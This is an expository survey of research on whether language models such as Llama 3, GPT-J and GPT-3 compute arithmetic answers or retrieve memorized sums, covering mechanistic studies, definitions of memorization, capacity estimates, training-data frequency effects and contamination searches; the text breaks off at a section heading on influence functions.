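# Computation and memorized retrieval of arithmetic facts in language models

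## What it means to compute a sum or to retrieve one

Given the text "36+59=", a large language model will almost always continue with 95. It may have stored that sum, since its training text includes much of the public web, where the sum very likely appears. Or it may work the answer out from the two numbers, in which case it would do just as well on a sum that nobody had ever written. *Semantic Deception* (2025), a paper on how models add when the surrounding text distracts them, includes a short survey of earlier studies and reports support for both explanations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of four models and concluded that they use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terms, because "memorize" has at least two meanings in this literature. It concerns only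 the answers a model gives directly, not those it reaches by writing out its carries or calling a calculator.

### From the prompt to the next token

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta with public weights, has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it reads "36+59=" as four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. GPT-J, an older open model, has single tokens only for numbers up to 361. Larger numbers are split into several tokens, so a model writes a large answer piece by piece.

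The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) has 32 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and the MLP, or feed-forward layer. Only attention moves information between positions, so it must bring any information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign, where the model predicts the answer. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it outputs 95 if that token has the highest score. A run from input to next token is called a forward pass, and the numerical state of any part during the run is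 called its activation.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, each of which fires for some inputs and then raises or lowers the scores of certain outputs. Following Geva and others, Nikankin and colleagues treat each neuron as an entry in a key-value memory. The key is the pattern that makes the neuron fire, and the value is what the neuron then writes into the vector. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for instance, fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the number tokens in that range. Every MLP therefore has a structure that suits lookup, but the entries might hold whole sums or something much smaller.

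In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can download them and examine their internals. An account of how they add has to explain their errors as well as their correct answers.

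### Three accounts of the same answer

The simplest account is *whole-sum retrieval*, in which the model stores an answer for each pair of operands (the numbers it has to add) and looks it up. Given 36 and 59, the model finds the entry for that pair and outputs the stored answer, 95. It doesn't use the fact that 36 is three tens and six ones. If the stored answer were 41, the model would output 41 by the same process.

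On the account of *combined partial facts*, the model stores small facts and combines several of them to find a sum. To add 36 and 59, for example, it might use one fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and another that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a number near 92. Neither fact is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced both facts in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered this sum.

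A *general procedure* is one rule that gives the answer for any pair of operands in its range when applied to their values. To add 36 and 59 by the school method, for example, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A network could use a less familiar procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that their models follow a "Clock" algorithm, which represents each number as a position on several dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, and a position on a straight line for its size. On the dial with 100 marks, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. Adding the angles gives 342 degrees, the mark for 95. On the dial with 10 marks, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540. That is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the mark for 5. The algorithm uses no stored answer for 36+59 or for 6+9.

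A procedure can be general even if it relies partly on memory. A child who knows the hundred one-digit sums by heart and adds column by column is following a general procedure, because the carrying rule combines the memorized sums in the same way for every pair of numbers, so the same hundred sums are enough for any pair. A collection of partial facts is not guaranteed to work for every pair, since it may contain many facts that help identify the right answer for some pairs and too few for others.

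### Two senses of "memorized"

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization by comparing training runs. A training algorithm memorizes an example if models that had the example in training get it right while models that trained on everything else tend to get it wrong. For an example *i* in a training set *S*:

memorization of *i* = Pr[correct on *i* after training on *S*] − Pr[correct on *i* after training on *S* without *i*]

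The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, and Feldman suggests a fixed threshold such as 0.5. Suppose 98 of 100 models trained with "36+59=95" answer the sum correctly, as do 95 of 100 trained without it. The score is the difference, 0.03, so the sum does not count as memorized. If only 10 of the models trained without it answer correctly, the score is 0.88, and the sum does count as memorized.

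Measuring this takes a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that scoring 50,000 examples directly, with an error below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, and, for each example, compared the classifiers that had seen it with those that had not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this idea for language models under the name counterfactual memorization. In practice the measure is limited to small language models, because nobody trains thousands of copies of a large one.

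In the mechanistic sense, an answer is retrieved if the model reads it from a stored entry for that input during a single forward pass, regardless of training history. Feldman's score does not measure the model's internal processing, so the two can give different results, and for arithmetic they easily do.

If "36+59=95" occurs 500 times in the training text, deleting one copy changes nothing, so Feldman's score for that copy is near zero even though the model may well have stored the sum. To test for this, one can delete every copy, and perhaps every copy of 59+36 as well. The score can also miss partial facts. A model can learn that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 from thousands of different sums, so it still learns this when 36+59 is withheld. Each step of the answer is then a lookup, though no single sum has a high score. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo,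 Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a model has to remember facts such as Paris being the capital of France, but that these facts are not tied to any particular sentence in the training text.

The disagreement also runs in the opposite direction. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had false answers, such as 3012+2473=7143 instead of 5485. They changed every digit so that a partly correct addition could not lead to the false answer. The model reproduced nearly all the false answers and still added unseen pairs correctly. Feldman's score for the false sums must be close to 1, since a model that had not been trained on 7143 as the answer to 3012+2473 would be very unlikely to produce it.

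However, the model does not seem to look up the false answers. Du and colleagues found that at layer 2 it favoured the true leading digit for about half of the falsified sums and the false one for about a tenth. One layer later, it favoured the false digit for almost all of them. They also disabled pairs of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. This weakened the false answers moderately, and by a similar amount whether the heads carried the thousands digits or the hundreds digits, whereas a lookup that depends on the whole input should fail badly when part of it is missing. For the false sum 3536+4028=6108 (the correct answer is 7564), the most influential neuron fires for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Learning the false answer cut the neuron's activation on that sum from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its broad pattern in place. The memory seems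 to be a local change to the mechanism the model uses for addition. This evidence comes from one very small model, and true sums would give it no reason to make such changes. Still, it no longer looks safe to infer that a model has a table entry for an example because it needed to see that example.

Much of the wider literature uses another definition of memorization. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), for instance, counts a text as memorized if the model, given the beginning, reproduces the rest word for word. This test can't separate computation from retrieval in arithmetic. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can give the answer to an addition without having seen the equation before, and a correct answer matches the text word for word whether the model computed it or retrieved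 it.

### How large a table would fit

A model that retrieves whole sums must store them in its parameters. Two numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198, so each answer takes log₂ 199, or about 7.6 bits. Storing the answers for all 10,000 ordered pairs would take about 76,000 bits. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of pairs by 100.

To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 28.8 billion bits.

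| Operands | Ordered pairs | Bits per answer | Bits for the full table | Share of 28.8 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 10⁴ | 7.6 | 76 thousand | 0.0003% |
| 0 to 999 | 10⁶ | 11.0 | 11 million | 0.04% |
| 0 to 9,999 | 10⁸ | 14.3 | 1.4 billion | 5% |
| 0 to 99,999 | 10¹⁰ | 17.6 | 176 billion | 610% |

An 8-billion-parameter model has room for a full addition table of four-digit numbers but not of five-digit numbers. The capacity figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain, because it comes from models with at most about 7 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found a lower capacity of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets of random facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for another family of small transformers. Even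 at 0.78 bits, the four-digit table would take up less than a quarter of the model's capacity. At 3.6 bits, the five-digit table would still be three times too big, even if one entry served for both 36+59 and 59+36. A model with a trillion parameters would have room for the five-digit table but not a six-digit one.

In one experiment, Basareh and colleagues trained a transformer on random facts built from 96 subjects and 96 relations, with an arbitrary answer for each of the 9,216 pairs. The set is nearly the size of a two-digit addition table, but its answers follow no pattern. The transformer memorized the whole set at a width of 45, which by their formula for a one-layer model means about 34,000 parameters, including embeddings. An 8-billion-parameter model has over 200,000 times as many.

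A model with enough capacity to store a table of sums may still not learn it, because training may not repeat each sum often enough. Basareh and colleagues cite a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that models store 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. An equation adding two four-digit numbers takes at least eight Llama 3 tokens, so 1,000 exposures to all 10⁸ of them would take at least 800 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training. Web text seems very unlikely to contain that much four-digit addition. For two-digit sums, the same calculation gives 50 million tokens, a negligible share of the training data.

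The capacity calculation for a "full table" also treats each answer as an independent fact, but sums are related to one another. Basareh and colleagues found that models need less width to store facts with regularities, such as relations that hold in both directions. A network could use the regularities of addition to fit a five-digit table into less space, but the more it does so, the more it relies on a procedure rather than a table. So an 8-billion-parameter model that reliably adds five-digit numbers cannot be storing every sum separately. For a sum as small as 36+59, capacity does not determine whether the model computes the answer or retrieves it.

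### Circuits, probes and activation patching

A *circuit* is the subset of a network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on one task. To check a candidate circuit for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activation of every part outside it with that part's average over many arithmetic prompts, then measured how much of the correct answer's score remained. In Llama 3 8B, a circuit made of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers kept 96% of the score on average across the four basic operations. This narrows down which parts do the arithmetic, but not whether they store a table of answers or carry out a rule.

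A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the answer from 1,000 candidates, and these probes did well only at the final position, from layer 16 onward. Other probes have smaller targets, such as the digit, the incoming carry and the raw column sum in *The Shape of Addition* (2026). A probe can do the arithmetic itself. For example, a linear probe that memorizes every combination of leading digits predicts the leading digit of the sum rather well. For this reason, Du and colleagues also used a method on their addition task that needs no training and applies the model's own output step to earlier layers. A property can also be readable from the activations without helping the model much. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), a probe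 could read the last digits of both operands in a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, but hardly the last digit of their sum. Improving the representation did not stop the model's accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers.

*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses an activation. The researcher saves an activation from one prompt, puts it in place of the corresponding activation during a run on another prompt, and measures how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues ran "226−68=" and replaced the activation of one part of the model at a time with its activation from "21+17=". If a swap makes 158 less probable or 38 more probable, that part affects the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead start from a prompt with the wrong first operand, insert an activation from the prompt with the right one, and measure how far the score of the right answer recovers. *A Mechanistic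 Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier methodological work that the result can depend heavily on the choice of prompts, the size of the swapped part and the measure of success.

Failed activation swaps are especially hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped activations between paired addition problems, where one problem had a carry into a given column and the other did not. None of the 64 pairs showed the change in answer that a different carry would require. The model may not store a carry in that form, or the researchers may have swapped activations in the wrong place. The paper acknowledges that the result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

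### What each account predicts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that a model that has learned a general procedure for multiplication should do about equally well at multiplying by 24 and by 23, however often each number occurs in its training text. However, a model might apply a correct rule and still do worse on a rare number because it represents that number's value badly.

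A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a procedure for addition inside it may work only up to a certain number of digits. Failure on very long numbers therefore does not rule out such a procedure. Scattered failures on short numbers are harder to reconcile with one. If a model instead retrieves partial facts about a sum, its errors should follow a recognizable pattern, such as an answer of about the right size with the wrong last digit.

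Testing a model on sums that researchers deliberately kept out of training is the most direct test of whether it retrieves whole sums. This test is much less useful for distinguishing retrieval of partial facts from use of a procedure, because the model can still learn from the remaining sums that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a last digit of 5. To distinguish the two, researchers need to withhold the partial facts as well, or intervene on an intermediate value that the model uses to reach the answer, such as the last digit or a carry. Each kind of evidence has a gap that another can fill, so the strongest design collects several kinds on one model.

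| | Whole-sum retrieval | Combined partial facts | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training text | Accuracy follows how often the whole sum occurs | Accuracy follows how often the pieces occur, and only weakly the whole sum | About equal for all operands the model represents well |
| Longer numbers | Accuracy collapses as pairs outgrow the training text and the storage | Accuracy falls unevenly; wrong answers are often partly right | Accuracy holds up to the limit of the range, then breaks |
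| Withheld sums | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Mostly right if other sums supply the pieces | Right throughout the range |
| Internal interventions | No intermediate quantity to change; removing an entry harms one sum | Changing one piece changes the matching part of the answer; removing it harms the sums that share it | Changing an operand's value or a carry shifts the answer as the rule requires, for every pair |

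## Accuracy and how often numbers occur in the training text

A model that retrieves whole sums should be most accurate on the sums that appear most often in its training text. Testing this requires access to that text, which few developers publish. EleutherAI trained GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo models on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often numbers occur in the Pile and compared the counts with the models' accuracy.

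### The frequency gap in GPT-J

The researchers tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They asked short questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first operand below 100 and a second from 1 to 50, for a total of 5,000 questions each for addition and multiplication. They put 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 worked examples before each question and averaged each result over five random choices of examples. They also counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, and how often two numbers occur within five words of each other.

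Their main measure, which they call the performance gap, is the *frequency gap*:

frequency gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of items − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

In multiplication, the item is the first operand. For 24, we count its occurrences in the Pile and average GPT-J's accuracy over 24×1, 24×2 and so on up to 24×50. We do the same for the other 99 first operands. The Pile contains 24 more often than 23, and given two worked examples, GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate on 24. The gap is the average accuracy for the ten most common numbers minus the average for the ten least common, so it compares numbers that differ much more in frequency than 24 and 23 do.

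With two examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the ten most common first operands than for the ten least common, so it must have got at least 77.6% right for the most common and at most 22.4% for the least common. On addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Without examples, it got only 5.4% of the multiplications and 1.6% of the additions right. Two examples can hardly teach a model to add, so they probably just showed it what kind of answer to give. Going from two examples to 16 made little difference to accuracy on either operation.

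Razeghi and colleagues also asked the models to convert units of time, which means multiplying by a fixed number. They counted how often the number to be converted occurs near its unit, such as 24 near "hours". With 16 examples, GPT-J converted hours to minutes correctly 42.8% of the time, with a gap of 80.1 points. Converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number, was the exception. With two examples, the model got 76.5% right with a gap of 38.8 points, but with 16 it got 100% right and had no gap.

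The smaller GPT-Neo models were less accurate, and again their correct answers were mostly to questions with common numbers. Because a general procedure should not be more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones, the researchers infer that these models probably depend on overlap between the questions and their training text. They add that a search for exact test sums, like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-3's training data, would miss this kind of influence. However, they say they are "not making a causal claim" and that other factors may explain the correlation. They also say that even a gap of zero would probably not show that a model reasons.

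### Common numbers are also easier

The most obvious of these other factors is difficulty. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), the numbers in training text are mostly round numbers, common dates and small integers. So the ten most common numbers below 100 probably include 1, 2 and 10. Multiplying by 1 means copying the other number, and multiplying by 10 means adding a zero, which GPT-J could do perfectly in the decades task. The ten least common probably include numbers like 83, and a schoolchild who knows how to multiply would also make more mistakes with 83 than with 10.

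The length of the answer matters too. GPT-J needs more than one token to write many numbers above 361. When the first operand is 7, all 50 products are at most 350, but when it is 83, only four are below 361. The largest sum in the addition questions is 149, so the model never needs more than one token to write a sum. This may be one reason the gap was so much smaller for addition.

Comparing 24 with 23 avoids most of this, because the two numbers are almost the same size and each has 15 products up to 361. But they still differ in difficulty, because multiples of 24 are always even and so have only five possible last digits, while multiples of 23 can end in any of the ten. A model that has learned that even numbers have even multiples, and otherwise guesses the last digit, will be right about twice as often for 24.

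The same problem arises in later work. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a test of mathematical word problems, scores each question by summing the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The paper notes that a high score means both more digits to process and numbers that the model has probably seen less often. Either could be the cause if accuracy falls as the score rises. Separating them requires comparing many numbers of similar size and roundness that differ in frequency, or estimating both effects together in a regression. The GPT-J gaps were not adjusted in either way, so some unknown part of the 77.6 points comes from the difference between easy and hard multiplication.

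### Imprecise number embeddings

Rare numbers may also be badly represented. A model starts from a vector for each token, called an embedding, which it learns in training. If the embedding of 83 is slightly off, so that later layers treat the number as 82, even a correct rule gives the answer for 82. Training adjusts the input embedding of a rare token less often, so we might expect more such errors with rare numbers. Razeghi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only common numbers, and even the rarest of these occur millions of times in the Pile.

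Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested how accurately embeddings represent numbers in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. For each model, they trained probes to read a number from its embedding and tested them on numbers left out of training. The best probe was designed for embeddings that follow waves of different lengths, much like the dials in the Clock algorithm. It recovered the right number almost every time in nearly all the models, which suggests that most numbers start out well represented. Earlier probes had done badly because they were designed for embeddings that follow a straight line.

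The researchers then checked how many arithmetic errors involved one of the few numbers that the probe misread. The share ranged from 41% of the addition errors in OLMo 2 13B to none of the subtraction errors in Llama 3 8B. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the problems contained a misread number. We can work this out for Llama 3 1B because the paper lists its misread numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). The addition problems used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only misread number that could appear as an operand. Problems with a 4 make up about 0.4% of the addition problems but 4.6% of the errors, if the same four misreadings underlie both analyses. Subtraction shows no such excess, since misread numbers appear in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors.

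Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers until the probe read them correctly, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions that involved any of the four, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is causal evidence that imprecise embeddings produce some errors, though most of the errors remained and the researchers call the experiment anecdotal in scale. The experiment gives little support to the idea that rarity makes embeddings imprecise, because 0 and 4 must be among the most common numbers in any training text.

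*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) points to the same conclusion, although it tested a different kind of model. It found no consistent advantage for common numbers in text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. The study had no counts from the training text, so it estimated each number's frequency from the length of its embedding vector.

Good representations of numbers seem to matter a lot while a model is still learning. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), researchers trained small models from scratch on text mixed with 7% arithmetic, using operands from 0 to 999. A model with whole-number tokens needed a median of 205 million tokens of training to reach 90% on withheld problems. It needed only 37 to 41 million when they pushed its representations of numbers toward a suitable geometry early in training. A model that split numbers into single digits needed 31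 million without that push. It had only ten number tokens to learn, all very common. If a model learns good representations of some numbers later than others, it could show a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers partway through training even though it is learning a general procedure.

### Counting single numbers or whole equations

If a model retrieves whole sums from memory, its accuracy on 23×18 should depend on how often it has read 23×18=414, not on how often it has read 23. Most occurrences of 23 in the Pile are presumably dates, ages, page numbers and the like, which don't help a model store a product. An accuracy gap between common and rare operands is therefore only indirect evidence of retrieval. The gap could equally arise because the model represents the rare numbers badly or because they are harder to calculate with.

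A count of how often 23 occurs near 414 is closer to what retrieval requires. The first operand and the answer together determine the second operand, since 414÷23=18, so this count picks out a single product. If GPT-J retrieves whole products, its accuracy should follow this count more closely than it follows the count of 23 alone. Razeghi and colleagues calculated the gap in both ways, and also for the two operands without the answer:

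| GPT-J task | Worked examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first operand (points) | Gap by both operands (points) | Gap by first operand and answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

The accuracy gap between problems with common and rare numbers is always largest when the count includes the answer, as expected if models retrieve memorized answers. For addition with 16 examples, this gap is almost twice as large as when only the first operand is counted.

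Facts that a model can only recall show a similar pattern. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as the capital of France in GPT-J and in OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public. They measured how well a linear formula captures the model's step from subject to answer. This measure tends to be higher when the model recalls the facts more accurately. In the OLMo models, it had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer occur together, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone, and 0.59 with that of the answer alone.

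The larger gaps in GPT-J could still arise without any stored sums. Ranking single operands compares 100 numbers, each averaged over the same 50 second operands. But the pair ranking compares individual problems, so the second operand also affects the difficulty, and the gap can widen because the most common pairs will tend to consist of two small or round numbers. The counts are also rough, since a phrase like "24 to 48 hours" counts as an occurrence of 24 near 48 even though it has nothing to do with adding 24 to itself.

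Another possibility is that the model favors common answers when it is uncertain. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that small digits are much more common than large ones in the training text of OLMo 2, roughly as Benford's law predicts for the first digits of naturally occurring numbers. They then gave six open models problems whose correct answers contain all ten digits equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B, for instance, the digit 1 often made up over 12% of the output instead of 10%. The bias was even stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer. A model with this bias will be right more often when the answer is a common number, whether or not the equation appeared in its training text.

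In a variant of the original experiment, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "plus" with the symbol #, so that GPT-J had to infer from the examples that it should add. With 16 examples, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 26.2%, and the accuracy gap between common and rare first operands rose from 16.4 to 38.5 points. The operands and correct answers were unchanged, so frequency must affect how well the model recognizes the task or carries it out, in addition to any effect on which sums it has stored.

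A better test of retrieval would compare arithmetic problems whose numbers are equally common individually but occur together at different rates. If 23 and 414 are no rarer than the numbers in a similarly difficult multiplication problem, but occur near each other far less often, only retrieval gives a clear reason to expect lower accuracy. The published accuracy gaps for GPT-J do not include this comparison.

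### Repetitions and newer models

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on EleutherAI models trained on the same text in the same order. The developers saved each model many times during training, so they could count only the numbers that had appeared in its training text by each save. With four worked examples in the prompt, the multiplication gap of the 12-billion-parameter model grew from 13.2 points after about 27 billion tokens to 75.6 after 300 billion. The gap grew from 12.6 to 66.0 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but only from 7.8 to 12.8 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

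Biderman and colleagues conclude that the link between frequency and accuracy emerges in larger models. But the small models got few answers right at any frequency, so their accuracy could not differ much between common and rare numbers. The growth of this gap during training is also ambiguous. The 12-billion-parameter model may have stored more products of common numbers, or it may have been learning to multiply and learned the easy numbers first. In the second case, the gap would shrink once the model learned the hard ones. Training stopped at 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what Llama 3 was trained on, so we can't tell whether the gap would have shrunk with more training.

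This seems to be the latest direct repetition of the test with arithmetic. Nobody appears to have published the same test for OLMo 2, even though its training text is public. For addition, the error rates that Kadlčík and colleagues measured limit how large the gap can be. OLMo 2 13B got only 0.21% of sums wrong with operands from 1 to 499 and no worked examples. If all these errors fell on sums whose first operand was in the least common tenth, the model would still get 97.9% of those sums right, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

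| Model | Addition errors (%) | Largest possible gap by first operand (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21 | 100 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 11.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 2.4 |

GPT-J had a gap of 16.8 points on easier sums when given two examples. A gap that large is impossible on short additions in the larger of these newer models. It could still exist in the smallest models, or on harder problems such as multiplication, for which there are no comparable figures. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that the leading models of early 2026 add less accurately as the numbers get longer, and traces some of the errors to misaligned digits.

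The disappearance of the gap doesn't show that these models compute their answers. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample room to memorize all of these sums, which would also eliminate the gap. The frequency test is informative only when a model makes enough mistakes to show a pattern.

Frequency still has clear effects in newer models on tasks other than arithmetic. For example, *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo 2 is better at confirming that a famous person has an obscure sibling than that the obscure person has the famous sibling. But this study, like the work on GPT-J, made its comparison after training, and researchers have to change the training text to establish a cause.

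Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on documents selected to match the word frequencies of seven target tests. On one of their corpora, accuracy on those tests rose with every step toward a closer match, while accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. None of the tests was about arithmetic. Razeghi (2024), in *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data*, tested addition and multiplication and found that training only on mathematical text improved simple arithmetic, while code made it worse. Changing the type of text affects much more than the frequency of numbers, since mathematical text also contains more worked calculations.

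In the most relevant of these experiments, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*) trained small models from scratch and asked them to compare quantities, such as the areas of France and Brazil. Here too, larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is 0.62), so the researchers used a regression that included both the number of mentions and the true area. At first, the models tended to pick the country mentioned more often in their training text, which in this example is France. Later they tended to pick whichever country came first, or whichever came last, in the question. With enough examples of the task in their training text, they finally picked the larger country.

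When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country occurred, the early preference for common names was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. The phases came in the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared in every task. In the small models, a slight advantage for common names remained even after they had learned to compare areas. If arithmetic develops in a similar way, GPT-J could show a gap because it was partway to learning a general procedure, and a small gap could persist even after a model has learned one.

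## Whether the tested sums were in the training data

A model can't have stored a sum that never appeared in its training text. If researchers search that text for their test problems and find hardly any, the model must be getting most of its correct answers without recalling stored sums. OpenAI published the best-known search of this kind in 2020 for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters.

### The GPT-3 search

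In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random three-digit additions and 2,000 random three-digit subtractions, after giving it a few worked examples. It got 80.2% of the additions and 94.2% of the subtractions right. The researchers then searched the training data for these problems, written in the form "412 + 365 =" or "412 plus 365". They found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions, and concluded that GPT-3 could have memorized only "a trivial fraction of the correct answers".

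If GPT-3 got these scores by recalling whole sums, its training text would have to contain about 1,600 of the additions, over 90 times as many as the search found, and about 1,900 of the subtractions, over 900 times as many. Each problem would also have to appear often enough for the model to learn it. GPT-3 was also more accurate on subtraction, which had fewer matches, though subtraction may be easier for it in other ways.

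Brown and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was trying to calculate. Missed carries are evidence against whole-sum retrieval, because looking up 36+59 in a memorized table would not be especially likely to produce 85. But a model that has memorized the one-digit sums and combines them badly would make the same mistake, so missed carries aren't evidence for a general procedure over combining memorized facts.

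The search covered only three-digit problems. There are only a hundredth as many two-digit sums, so web text must include a much larger share of them. GPT-3 got all its two-digit additions right, but we can't determine from the search whether it computed or recalled the answers.

GPT-3 may also have recalled some much longer sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678+87654321, but gave the same answer for 12345678+8765432, when the correct answer is 21111110. The researchers guess that it remembered the first sum from the internet. This is a single example, and GPT-3 may have misread the second problem, which differs only by a missing final digit.

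### Sums in other forms

Training text contains sums in many forms besides the two in the GPT-3 search. The numbers may be in the opposite order, in a spreadsheet column, or in a table of prices with a total at the bottom. An obituary of someone who was born in 1936 and died in 1995 at the age of 59 contains 36+59=95 without a plus sign. Learning to predict the last number in such a text trains the model on the sum. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) lists test prompts that include stories about spans of time and accumulating objects, as well as "the sum of" two numbers. Neither GPT-3 search form would match "the sum of 36 and 59".

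The search can also overcount, since "412 plus 365" is a match even if the answer doesn't follow. Razeghi and colleagues consider the search insufficient because it doesn't account for simpler overlaps, such as the frequency of single numbers.

A more recent search had a similar result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports little exact overlap between its four-digit and six-digit test sums and OLMo 3's public post-training data, the examples used to turn the base model into an assistant. The paper notes that these sums may still have appeared in the model's pretraining text, which is far larger.

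Researchers could now search that text too. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a study of how readily models reproduce their training data, indexed about 6 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's pretraining data. The index takes up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. Such an index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all copies of "36+59=95" are next to each other and a program can count them without reading the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a set of arithmetic problems.

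*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of index to match a model's answers with its training data in a few seconds. The system covers all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters. In one example, the model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and one step of its solution, 10!/(4!(10−4)!) = 210, appeared word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as the cause of the answer. This match is unsurprising, since a model that worked out the step itself would probably write it in the same standard notation. The system keeps only the matches that are longest and contain the rarest tokens, about 23 matches for an answer of average length, so it would usually leave out a sum as short as 36+59=95.

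### Tracing answers with influence functions

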